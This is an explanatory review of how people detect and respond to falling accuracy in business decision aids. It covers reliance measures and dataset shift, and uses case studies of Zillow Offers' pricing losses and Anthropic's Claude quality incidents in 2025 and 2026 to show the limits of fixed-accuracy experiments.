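# Detecting Changes in the Accuracy of Decision Aids in Changing Business Environments

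## Decision aids, their accuracy, and how far people rely on them

A decision aid is a model, rule or software system that gives a recommendation or forecast to a person who makes the final decision. Businesses use decision aids to set budgets, approve loans, plan stock and price contracts. An aid is useful only while it is accurate enough, and its accuracy can fall when the business environment changes, for example, when energy prices rise, a new kind of customer arrives or a factory replaces its machines. The aid keeps producing answers in the same format and at the same speed, so a user may not notice that the advice has got worse and may keep following it when her own judgement would be better.

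A simple decision aid can forecast a factory's overhead, the costs that no single product causes, such as heating, supervision and maintenance. It predicts next month's overhead from the planned machine hours, and a financial controller then decides what figure to budget. *An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment* describes a laboratory experiment on this task, in which the aid's recommendations became inaccurate after conditions shifted. A credit score condenses an applicant's financial history into one number. The lender's cut-off turns that number into a recommendation to approve or refuse, and a loan officer decides. A language model can draft an analysis of, say, whether a supplier is likely to go bankrupt. Its advice is several paragraphs of argument, so somebody has to pick out the recommendation before anyone can score it as right or wrong.

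An autopilot is not a decision aid under this definition, because it acts by itself until someone intervenes. However, much of the older evidence comes from autopilots, plant controllers and similar automation, and it probably applies only partly to business advice.

### Accuracy

The accuracy of yes/no recommendations is the share that turn out to be correct. If 86 of 100 credit recommendations prove correct, the aid's accuracy is 86%. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often call this "reliability". In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use the same measure for both the aid's recommendations and the decisions people make after seeing them. Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Where 95% of applicants repay, a rule that approves everybody is 95% accurate but useless, because it screens out none of the applicants who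 won't repay.

A forecast of overhead is almost never exactly right, so its accuracy means how small its errors are. One common measure is the average absolute error. If actual overhead is £10,000 above the forecast in one month, £20,000 below it in the next and £6,000 above it in the third, the average absolute error is £12,000. It would also be £12,000 if overhead were £12,000 above the forecast every month. That pattern is far more worrying, because an aid that always errs in one direction probably leaves out something about the business. Averaging the errors with their plus and minus signs distinguishes the two patterns.

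Any figure for a decision aid's accuracy, such as a supplier's claim of "86% accurate", describes its performance on particular cases over a particular period. For example, a credit aid might be right for 90% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones. In a year with 800 salaried and 200 self-employed applicants, it gets 720 plus 140 right, or 86%. If the lender then advertises to freelancers and the next thousand applicants split evenly, the aid gets 450 plus 350 right, or 80%, although it is unchanged and as accurate as before on each kind of applicant. Statisticians call a change in the mix of cases covariate shift, and distinguish it from concept drift, in which the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, similarly note that weather and poor maintenance can degrade automation until relying on it is no longer appropriate.

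### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate it, often on a scale from 1 to 7.

Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person's final decision follows the aid. A loan officer who would have made the same decision without the aid has not meaningfully relied on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the aid's recommendation when it differs from her own. If the officer and the aid would agree on 80 of 100 applications, and she follows the aid on 15 of the other 20, her reliance is 75%. Counting every match between her decisions and the aid's recommendations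 would give 95%, but 80 of those 95 matches are decisions she would have made anyway. For a numerical forecast, the equivalent measure is how far the person moves from her own estimate towards the forecast, as a fraction of the gap between them. A controller who would have budgeted £400,000, sees a forecast of £500,000 and settles on £475,000 has moved three quarters of the way.

Both calculations depend on what the person would have decided alone. Experimenters can ask before they show the advice. Businesses mostly do not, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that asking first may anchor people to their initial answer. Company records can still be useful. For example, Williams, in *The role of complexity within intelligent decision aids on user reliance*, drew on more than 4,900 transactions from one organisation that used an aid in its ordinary work.

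How much people trust an aid can differ greatly from how much they rely on it. One loan officer might rate the aid 6 out of 7 for trust but follow it in only 8 of 20 disagreements because she enjoys making the call herself. Her colleague might rate it 3 out of 7 but follow it in 18 of 20 because his manager wants a written justification for every departure. Lee and See give more realistic reasons, such as having no time to switch the automation on or finding that the effort outweighs the benefit. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI systems were bad at mathematics but used them anyway, one explaining that at two in the morning there was no other option.

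Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, which they call "dependence", and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. Raising an automated system's accuracy increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a moderate overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI's advice, but the correlation was negative within each of the three groups of participants (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35, the middle one not statistically significant). This suggests that differences between the groups produced the overall figure. Surveying staff about their confidence in an aid therefore does not show a firm whether they still follow it.

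### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on a decision aid when they follow it but would have decided better without it, and under-rely on it when they reject it but would have done better to follow it.

The 20 disputed loan applications can illustrate both under-reliance and over-reliance. When the officer and the aid disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the aid is right in 14 of the 20. An officer who always overrules it gets only 6 right, so under-reliance leaves her with 8 fewer correct decisions than if she had always followed it. Now suppose the lender expands into a new region, and the aid is right in only 6 of the next 20 disputes. An officer who always follows it gets 6 right, when she would have got 14 by using her own judgment. Over-reliance leaves her with 8 fewer correct decisions, although always following the aid was a good habit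 before the expansion.

Many researchers use a cruder definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which means scoring each decision in hindsight. Guo and colleagues object that this produces contradictions. In several experiments, people with an AI's advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which looks like under-reliance. Yet most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which the hindsight definition counts as over-reliance. Someone who follows a 90% accurate aid will accept a wrong answer one time in ten, but this is not a mistake on her part if she had no way to tell which answer was wrong.

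They instead compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. In the earlier example, the aid is right in 14 of 20 disputes. If 12 of the 20 concern salaried applicants, where the aid is right 11 times, and 8 concern self-employed applicants, where it is right 3 times, an officer who knows this should follow the aid for the salaried applicants and overrule it for the self-employed. She would then make 11 plus 5, or 16, correct decisions. The appropriate level of reliance is thus 12 out of 20, or 60%. An officer who always follows the aid gets 14 right and over-relies, even though the aid is more accurate than she is overall. One who follows it in 12 disputes picked at random has the right level of reliance but gets only about 11 right on average, because she follows it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the drop in performance from a wrong level of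 reliance "reliance loss" and the drop from choosing the wrong cases "discrimination loss".

When an aid's accuracy falls, a user who can recognise individual bad recommendations has some protection even if she never notices that the aid as a whole has got worse. Otherwise, she has to judge the aid by its track record and reduce her overall reliance on it when that record deteriorates.

### Why researchers first worried about ignored advice

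Early studies of decision aids mostly treated people's rejection of the aids as the problem. Researchers had found that aids compared well with human decision-makers on many tasks. They had also found that people did not fully rely on them, as *An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment* notes. If an aid is more accurate than its users on average, its accuracy is constant, and the users cannot tell its good advice from its bad, then relying on it more improves their decisions on average. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) says that earlier research concentrated on maximising how far people follow advice.

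That goal stops making sense once people readily follow aids that are sometimes wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite work from 2015 on "algorithm aversion", trusting computers less than is rational, and work from 2019 on the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation". Studies that measure whether reliance is appropriate came later. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured this from people's actual decisions and kept 22, most from 2023 to 2025.

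The order of events was different in transport and process control, where by the 1990s there was concern about both over-reliance on automation and rejection of it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called the first "misuse" and the second "disuse". Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Their case of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. The shipping case is the closer parallel to a business aid that goes out of date, because the system had stopped being accurate and the crew kept relying on it.

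### From a change in the business to a change in reliance

Five things have to happen before a user responds properly to a change in the business. The overhead forecast can illustrate all five. In this example, the aid predicts overhead of £200,000 a month plus £30 per machine hour, or £500,000 for a month of 10,000 machine hours.

1. The business changes. The factory installs an automated line that uses more power and needs more maintenance. If nothing of the kind has happened, and the controller concludes from a few bad months that the aid has deteriorated, she has raised a false alarm and gives up good advice because of bad luck.

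2. Accuracy falls. The true cost per machine hour is now £36, actual overhead comes to £560,000, and the forecast is £60,000 too low. Plenty of changes have no such effect. Had the factory merely changed its delivery company, overhead might have stayed where it was, and a controller who dropped the aid because the business felt different would be under-relying on it.

3. Evidence reaches the user. The most direct evidence is outcome feedback, which means learning after a decision what the correct answer was. The controller gets it when the accounts close, provided that someone puts the forecast next to the actual figure. A loan officer never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Where this link fails, paying closer attention does not help much. Without feedback, as Jones and colleagues found, an AI assistant that had been wrong four times running persuaded people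 as often as one that had been right four times running.

4. The user notices. If overhead normally strays £40,000 either side of the forecast, a single shortfall of £60,000 proves little, and the controller has to put several months together. Lee and See describe two ways for this to go wrong. Trust may barely move when the system's capability moves a great deal (they call this poor resolution), or it may follow the change only after a delay. In either case the evidence sits in the ledger while the controller goes on budgeting too little.

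5. The user changes her reliance. She might add £60,000 to each forecast or go back to her own estimate, and how far she should go depends on how good that estimate is. She may also do nothing, because the deadline is tight or company policy requires the aid's figure, and then she over-relies with her eyes open. Overshooting is possible too: if the forecast plus £60,000 would still beat her own guess, abandoning it altogether is under-reliance.

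The last link also feeds back into the third. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop: people who distrust a system stop using it and so see little of what it can do, while people who trust it highly may check it less often. Operators who take over a pump by hand can no longer observe how its automatic control would have performed. A decision aid is easier to monitor because its recommendation stays on the screen whether or not anyone follows it. A controller who has gone back to her own estimates can still compare the aid's forecast with the accounts each month. A fall in accuracy does the most harm to a user who follows every recommendation, and she may well have stopped making this comparison.

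## How a change in the business makes an aid less accurate

Analysts build most forecasting and scoring aids by fitting a rule to past cases. The rule predicts an outcome, such as a month's overhead, from what the firm knew beforehand, such as the machine hours planned for that month. It stays the same until somebody refits it, even if the business changes.

Statisticians write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. P(x) is how often each kind of case arrives, which for a lender is the mix of applicants. P(y) is how common each outcome is overall, such as the share of all applicants who default. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is how likely each outcome is for a case with particular inputs, such as the chance that a self-employed applicant with two years of accounts will default. A change in the business can alter any of these, and often alters several at once.

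### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. It made the credit aid in the previous section less accurate when more freelancers applied, but it can also make an aid more accurate. If 95% of that lender's applicants had been salaried, the aid would have been right 89% of the time instead of 86%.

The damage can be greater when the new cases are unlike anything in the data. An invented factory, smaller than the one in the previous section, uses an aid that forecasts monthly overhead as £20,000 plus £12 per machine hour. The analysts fitted that rule to months of between 2,000 and 5,000 hours. Above 5,000 hours the factory has to run a night shift, which adds £6 to the cost of each extra hour. When a large order raises the month's total to 7,000 hours, the aid forecasts £104,000, but the actual overhead is £116,000. P(y|x) hasn't changed, because a night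 shift would always have cost that much, but the analysts had no such month to learn from. The controller at least has a warning, because 7,000 hours is an unusual input.

### A change in how common the outcome is

Sometimes P(y) changes while each type of case looks the same as before. Suppose an aid that flags possibly fraudulent invoices catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. (These figures are invented too.) If 100 of 1,000 invoices are fraudulent, the aid flags 90 of them and 45 honest ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. The firm then drops its worst suppliers, and only 20 of the next 1,000 invoices are fraudulent. The aid now flags 18 of them and 49 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong.

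Overall accuracy has barely changed, from 94.5% to 94.9%, because the aid correctly passes so many honest invoices. A clerk who checks only the flagged invoices would rightly say that the aid had become useless, while a manager who reads the overall figure would rightly say that it had slightly improved.

Strictly, P(y|x) has also changed, since a flagged invoice is now much less likely to be fraudulent. But fraudulent invoices still look the way they did before, so the analysts can keep what the aid has learned about them and just require stronger evidence before it flags an invoice.

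### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so the aid can be wrong even on ordinary cases. The invented factory's aid forecasts overhead as £20,000 plus £12 per machine hour. The firm then changes its production process, and the true relation becomes £26,000 plus £15 per hour. In a month of 4,000 hours, the aid forecasts £68,000 but overhead is £86,000. Of the £18,000 gap, £6,000 comes from higher fixed costs and £12,000 from the extra £3 per hour.

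| Machine hours | Aid's forecast | Actual overhead | Shortfall | Shortfall as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | £44,000 | £56,000 | £12,000 | 21% |
| 3,000 | £56,000 | £71,000 | £15,000 | 21% |
| 4,000 | £68,000 | £86,000 | £18,000 | 21% |
| 5,000 | £80,000 | £101,000 | £21,000 | 21% |

The machine hours for every month in the table fall within the range the analysts used. Software that monitors only the inputs would therefore detect nothing unusual, and neither would a controller who reviewed the planned hours before accepting the forecast. The error shows up only when someone compares the forecast with the accounts.

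The aid is still useful. It ranks the months correctly, and a controller who raised every forecast by 27% would come within £600 of the actual figure in all four. This correction works partly because fixed costs and hourly costs happened to rise by similar proportions. If only fixed costs had risen, adding the same sum each month would have worked better. To tell which correction to use, she needs at least two months with different hours, and more if overhead also varies for other reasons.

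### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The new production process is a sudden change. The forecasts are good until it starts and £18,000 short in a typical month afterwards. Averaging over a long record then makes the change harder to detect. Two months after the change, a controller who averages the errors of the past twelve months finds an average shortfall of only £3,000, because the forecasts were good in ten of those months.

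Gradual change is harder to see from one month to the next. If wages and electricity push the hourly cost up by 10p a month, the forecast for 4,000 hours is £400 short after one month, £4,800 short after a year and £12,000 short after thirty months. Each month's error is only £400 larger than the last, so the controller needs the long record to see the change.

Some changes recur, such as the seasons. If an aid leaves out heating, its forecasts will be too low every winter and become accurate again every spring. A controller who stops using it in February does so just before it improves, and analysts who refit it using only the winter months will make its forecasts too high in July. Adding the season as an input corrects this, but it requires records that cover several winters.

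In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of machine-learning model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, then measured how error changed with time since training. The models got worse in 91% of cases. Some declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. The 91% figure measures only how often models got worse, so a firm cannot use it to estimate how much accuracy its own aid will lose in a year. The abrupt failures do suggest that an aid can become inaccurate even after a good first year.

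### Faulty data

An aid can also become less accurate when nothing about the factory's costs has changed. Suppose that some machines stop reporting to the planning system, so it records 3,000 hours instead of the true 4,000. The original aid then forecasts £56,000 when the correct figure is £68,000. This looks like concept drift to a controller who sees only the forecast and the accounts.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the analysts assume that costs have risen and refit the aid to the faulty records, they will get a rule of £20,000 plus £16 per recorded hour. This rule works well until an engineer repairs the data feed. The aid then receives the true 4,000 hours and forecasts £84,000, which is £16,000 too high. Somebody who knows the shop floor could have caught the original fault quickly if the screen had shown the hours used in the forecast.

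### When the supplier changes the model

A firm that uses a hosted language model sends its questions to a model on the supplier's computers. The supplier can alter the model, the standing instructions that go with each question, or the machines that run the model, so the firm may get worse answers even if it has changed nothing itself.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three infrastructure faults intermittently made the answers of Anthropic's Claude language models worse between August and early September 2025. The company attributes the whole episode to bugs and says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

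The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the error far more common, and it reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second bug, a faulty setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. A third sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration when the software was picking the next word.

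Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had missed the deterioration, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. As late as 12 September, Anthropic added another affected model to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident.

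Users noticed the fault before the supplier's tests detected it, but some of their early complaints were probably about ordinary bad answers, since fewer than one request in a hundred went to a wrong server for most of August. Users were helped by the fault's uneven spread among them. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

Suppose, for illustration, that answers are right 90% of the time normally and 60% of the time when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, average accuracy falls by about a quarter of a percentage point, which an evaluation could easily miss. For a user whose requests keep going there, accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. Anthropic gives the share of requests affected but not how much worse the answers were, so nobody can calculate the true figures from its account.

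A firm also cannot tell how exposed it was from its supplier's name alone. Around 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of all Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI they stayed below 0.0004%.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time confined to Claude Code and two related products. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users had been complaining for six weeks before the company published an explanation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three deliberate changes, one of which contained a bug:

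- On 4 March the company lowered the default "effort" setting, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was meant to do this once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. The company needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.
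- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

As in 2025, the company did not at first reproduce what users described, either in its staff's own use of the product or in its evaluations. One reason was that some staff were using a different version from the public. Claude Code is only partly a decision aid, because it writes and edits programs as well as giving advice, but the same kinds of change could affect any product built on a hosted model.

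A message inside the product explained one of these changes, the new effort setting, but most users left the setting where it was even after further notices. Announcing a change therefore does not ensure that users adjust to it. The changes also did not affect the interface that other companies' software uses to call Claude directly, so a firm could have had an unaffected aid in one department and a degraded one in another, both called Claude.

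### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, ran Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. It closed the business in November 2021, citing inaccurate price forecasts as the main reason. The case is useful because Zillow published many of the figures, though they do not support the simple explanation that an algorithm failed and lost a large amount of money.

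The pricing algorithm was originally a decision aid in the sense used here. Zillow based its offers on the algorithm and input from specialist pricing analysts, according to a court's summary of an investor lawsuit that Zillow (2026) later filed with the US Supreme Court. On its earnings call, Zillow (2021) said the business depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. It had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on the homes it sold. Instead, it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth, before interest. For a house that sells for $300,000, those percentages equal a profit of about $17,000 and a loss of $15,000 to $21,000.

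The second-quarter profit was already almost three times the permitted margin. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said on the call that the forecasting process had not kept up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of the year. Meanwhile, the company had decided to expand because its first-quarter results were good. In the second half prices rose much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid more than it could expect to recover. In the shareholder letter, quoted in Mortgage News Daily's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down*, the company wrote that forecasts failed "in both directions by much more than we modeled as possible".

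An analyst on the call asked about losing money on houses while prices are rising. This can happen when prices rise more slowly than the buyer's model predicted. In an invented example, a model trained on months of 1.5% growth predicts that a $300,000 house will be worth about $328,000 in six months. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the house will be worth about $309,000. A buyer that based its offer on the higher figure has overpaid by about $19,000.

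This looks like concept drift, because recent growth no longer predicted the next few months' growth as it had before. That is an inference from Parker's explanation, which does not describe the model's inputs. Bank of America data in Fortune (2021) suggest that the market turned quickly. For homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, annual growth in the number of sales fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3% by the autumn. However, these figures measure the number of sales, and Zillow's problem was with prices.

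Zillow was buying homes quickly when the change came. It told shareholders that it held 665 homes at the end of September 2020. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow (2021) reported that it had reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Its home-buying segment lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, and the company planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.

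Most of the further losses were on homes that Zillow did not yet own but had agreed to buy at the old prices before it recognised the error. RISMedia (2021), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Zillow owned around 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract. The expected losses average a little over $30,000 per home across those 18,000 homes.

The closure had causes besides forecast error. Zillow could not renovate and resell its houses as fast as it bought them, which it blamed on shortages of labour and supplies as well as its own planning. Houses that wait longer for sale cost more to hold and need a forecast that reaches further ahead, so the backlog made any forecasting error more expensive. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the company could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets, but he was unwilling to risk the capital needed to make the business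 ten or twenty times larger now that he expected such shocks to recur.

The investors who sued Zillow put more of the blame on people. Their complaint (KTMC, 2026) alleges that executives thought the model was pricing houses too low to meet their purchase targets and added "overlays" to it. According to the court's summary, purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. A 7% increase on a $300,000 offer is $21,000, enough by itself to account for a loss at the bottom of Zillow's expected range. If the allegation is right, Zillow overpaid partly because its managers overruled the aid.

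PYMNTS reports that Zillow denies wrongdoing. Zillow does not seem to dispute that the overlays existed, since the appeals court records its argument that it first revealed them on 9 and 17 November 2021. Their effect on the losses is still only an allegation. The courts have so far decided that investors may sue as a group, and the Supreme Court's docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026) shows that on 5 October 2026 it declined to hear Zillow's appeal.

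The $304 million loss was itself an estimate, the gap between what Zillow had paid for the houses and what it then expected to sell them for. Three months later, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling homes faster and on better terms than it had projected, so its November estimates were probably too low. To divide the overpayment between the algorithm and the managers, an analyst would need the algorithm's original price for each house, Zillow's offer and the eventual sale price, but the published totals combine the effects of all three.

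## How experiments on decision aids differ from business use

Unlike an analyst of Zillow's losses, a researcher running an experiment can separate the aid's errors from the user's decisions, because she chooses every recommendation and records how each participant responds. She could also make the aid less accurate halfway through and see who notices. But experiments usually keep the aid's accuracy constant, so some researchers argue that little is known about how people respond when it falls.

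### Aids whose accuracy never changes

In *Decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and colleagues (2011) gave 403 students an aid that was right 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90% of the time. They also put the students under one to four kinds of pressure to perform, which made 20 groups of about 20 people. Each student saw only one level of accuracy, so the researchers could compare students who had a 90% aid with students who had a 60% aid, but could not observe how a student responded when an aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%.

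Even studies of how trust changes over time use this design. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants rated their trust after each of 40 recognition tasks, so the researchers could track how trust changed after each right or wrong recommendation. Each participant used an aid that stayed 70, 80 or 90% accurate throughout. The experiment in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used five accuracy levels between 62% and 70%, and the researchers fixed the number of each kind of mistake. At 62% accuracy, an automated threat detector gave 8 correct alerts and 36 false ones, missed 2 threats and correctly gave the all-clear 54 times.

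Such experiments do show that people respond to accuracy. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had more than 400 people play a game about drilling for oil, most of them with an aid that suggested where to drill. Players with a more accurate aid followed it more closely. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder et al. likewise found that people relied more on a more reliable AI in a betting task.

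Experiments that compare groups using aids of different but fixed accuracy don't show whether people would rely less on an aid that got worse. A participant whose aid is 60% accurate from the start sees about four mistakes in the first ten recommendations and has no reason to expect better. Suppose instead that a user's aid gets 90 of its first 100 recommendations right and then becomes 60% accurate. After ten more recommendations, it will have been right about 96 times out of 110, or 87%. If she judges the aid by its whole record, she will rely on it almost as much as before, and the difference in reliance between the fixed-accuracy groups will overstate how much she adjusts. That difference could also understate her adjustment, if four mistakes after a long run of good advice alarm her more than they would alarm a beginner. To find out which happens, researchers have to change the accuracy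 of an aid that people already know.

### A field study that the journal retracted

*Decision Aid Reliance* (Hunton, Arnold and Reck, 2010) seemed to offer evidence from professionals at work. It reported on analysts at a large mutual fund company who forecast other companies' earnings at the end of each quarter for a year. The analysts could consult a decision aid if they wished. According to the abstract, those who relied heavily on the aid made accurate forecasts whether or not the aid was accurate.

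The journal has since retracted the study. Bentley University investigated the study's lead author, James Hunton, and found that he had falsified data in two other papers (*Statement from Provost Michael J. Page*). The journal's editors then reviewed the analyst study and concluded that "no credible evidence exists to support the validity of the data in the ...", in a notice reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 33rd retraction* (2016). They found no evidence that Hunton's co-authors had taken part in any misconduct.

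The study is therefore not evidence of how analysts behave. Even with genuine data, it could have shown little about change. Four rounds of forecasts leave very few to compare before and after a fall in accuracy, and the abstract mentions no such fall. Comparing analysts who relied heavily on the aid with those who did not would also not show whether any of them had started relying on it less.

A university repository page for *Decision Aid Reliance* still gives the abstract without mentioning the paper's retraction, so readers can easily miss it. Meckfessel and Moehrle (2017), in *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature*, count more than 30 papers by Hunton that publishers retracted in 2015 and warn that later papers may have relied on their findings.

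Hunton also co-authored the 403-student experiment. The university's report called all his research at Bentley "suspect", and the journal that published the student experiment has retracted two of his other papers, according to Retraction Watch. The bibliographic record of the student experiment does not mark it as retracted. The experiment still illustrates the fixed-accuracy design well, but its findings on pressure and reliance need independent confirmation.

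### A review of six papers

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, more directly support the claim that researchers have neglected falling accuracy. They searched one database in November 2025 for empirical studies of AI advice in risky or conflicting situations, and kept six. They conclude that few of these studies measured what people did after an AI's performance fell.

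By the six studies' own accounts, only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately introduced AI errors and then measured reliance. Participants' reliance fell less than their trust ratings did. Another study varied the risk of the decision, and a third varied the explanations that came with the advice. The other three covered attitudes, adoption or ethics and did not test how people's behaviour changed after errors.

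Six papers are too few to describe a whole field, and Fike and colleagues say they did not attempt a comprehensive review. They searched only for papers that mentioned AI, trust or reliance, decision-making, and risk or conflicting information. The search could easily have missed a human-factors paper about "automation", or an accounting paper about a "decision aid", even if its whole subject was a fall in accuracy. The review is therefore better evidence of a gap in recent research on AI and risk than of a gap in research on automation generally.

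Fike and colleagues also criticise experiments that introduce an error on a single trial, because these show little about how reliance develops over repeated use. Even a good aid makes some mistakes, so a participant who sees one may be right to rely on the aid as much as before. Her response does not show whether she would notice if mistakes became twice as common.

### Why researchers keep accuracy fixed

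Fixed accuracy suits many research questions. A researcher studying why people reject good advice, or whether explanations help, has no reason to make the advice worse halfway through the experiment. Fixed accuracy also makes comparisons between aids easier to interpret. If researchers assign people to aids at random and those with the more accurate aid rely on it more, the difference in accuracy is the likely cause.

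Studying changes in accuracy requires many more groups than studying fixed levels. Five levels of accuracy need five groups, but every combination of a starting level and a later level needs 25, including the five in which nothing changes. To test all of these at four degrees of pressure, Gomaa and colleagues would have needed 100 groups of about four students each. Averages from such small groups would have varied too much to reveal any but very large effects. A researcher can avoid this by testing only one or two changes, but then learns only about those.

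Sessions are also short, and measuring reliance takes many decisions because it shows only when the person and the aid disagree. Suppose the participant's own answer differs from the aid's in ten of a session's 40 decisions. If the aid's accuracy falls halfway through, the researcher has about five disagreements from before the change and five from after it. A participant who follows the aid in four of the first five and three of the last five may have lost some confidence in it, or may have found one case easier. Averaging over many participants helps to measure the group's response but not any one person's.

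Improvement from practice can look like a response to a change in the decision aid. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used an AI's displayed confidence to judge whether its answers were right. They improved over the trials, even though the relationship between the AI's confidence and its accuracy stayed the same.

Fatigue may matter too. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports on people who judged new items without help after using an AI in the same session. Over four weeks, their accuracy on these items fell by 7.7 percentage points from one session to the next, compared with 3.5 points on items they judged before using the AI. The paper attributes the steeper decline at least partly to short-term dependence on the AI or tiredness.

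A researcher can allow for practice and fatigue by adding a control group whose aid stays the same. If reliance falls by 12 percentage points among people whose aid gets worse and by 5 points in the control group, the change in the aid accounts for about 7 points of the drop. The added group makes these experiments more expensive, but they are still possible.

Researchers also have to design much of the test themselves. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux name the lack of standard protocols as one reason trust in AI decision aids is hard to study. If two teams test different-sized changes in accuracy and measure users' responses differently, their results are hard to compare.

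### Differences between the laboratory and a business

*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues) used a task fairly close to a real business one. Participants managed a bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day, with an AI's advice in 30 of the rounds. Demand varied from day to day, but the range it came from never changed. The algorithm learned from past sales and came within about 3% of the best possible order by the last five rounds, so participants had no fall in accuracy to notice. Even if the researchers had added a fall in accuracy, the task would still differ from managing a real shop in ways that matter.

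Researchers who want to know whether people notice a change cannot announce it, but their procedure may still draw attention to the aid. A participant who must rate her trust in the aid after each of 40 decisions will probably watch its accuracy more closely than a controller who just needs a figure for the budget, so she will seem more alert than she would be at work. However, some business users have clues that participants lack. A controller who has watched engineers install a new production line has reason to doubt an old forecast before she sees an error. For visible changes like that, experiments may underestimate how many people would notice.

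A large, sudden fall in a decision aid's accuracy is easier to study in half an hour than a small or gradual one. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) uses data from a chess experiment with a large, sudden fall. Results from such experiments probably overestimate how often people would notice a small or gradual fall, for example as rising wages make a cost forecast less accurate.

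Participants in experiments usually learn the right answer at once. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) told people after every decision whether they and the AI had been right. In business, a controller waits for the month's accounts, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Experiments with prompt and complete feedback therefore make people look better at noticing changes in an aid's accuracy than they would be at work.

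The oil game is a little more realistic in this respect. Players see the yield of a location as soon as they drill there, but if they drill somewhere other than where the aid suggested, they do not see what its suggestion would have yielded. So a player who stops following the aid gets less direct evidence about whether the aid was right, as does a lender that refuses an applicant.

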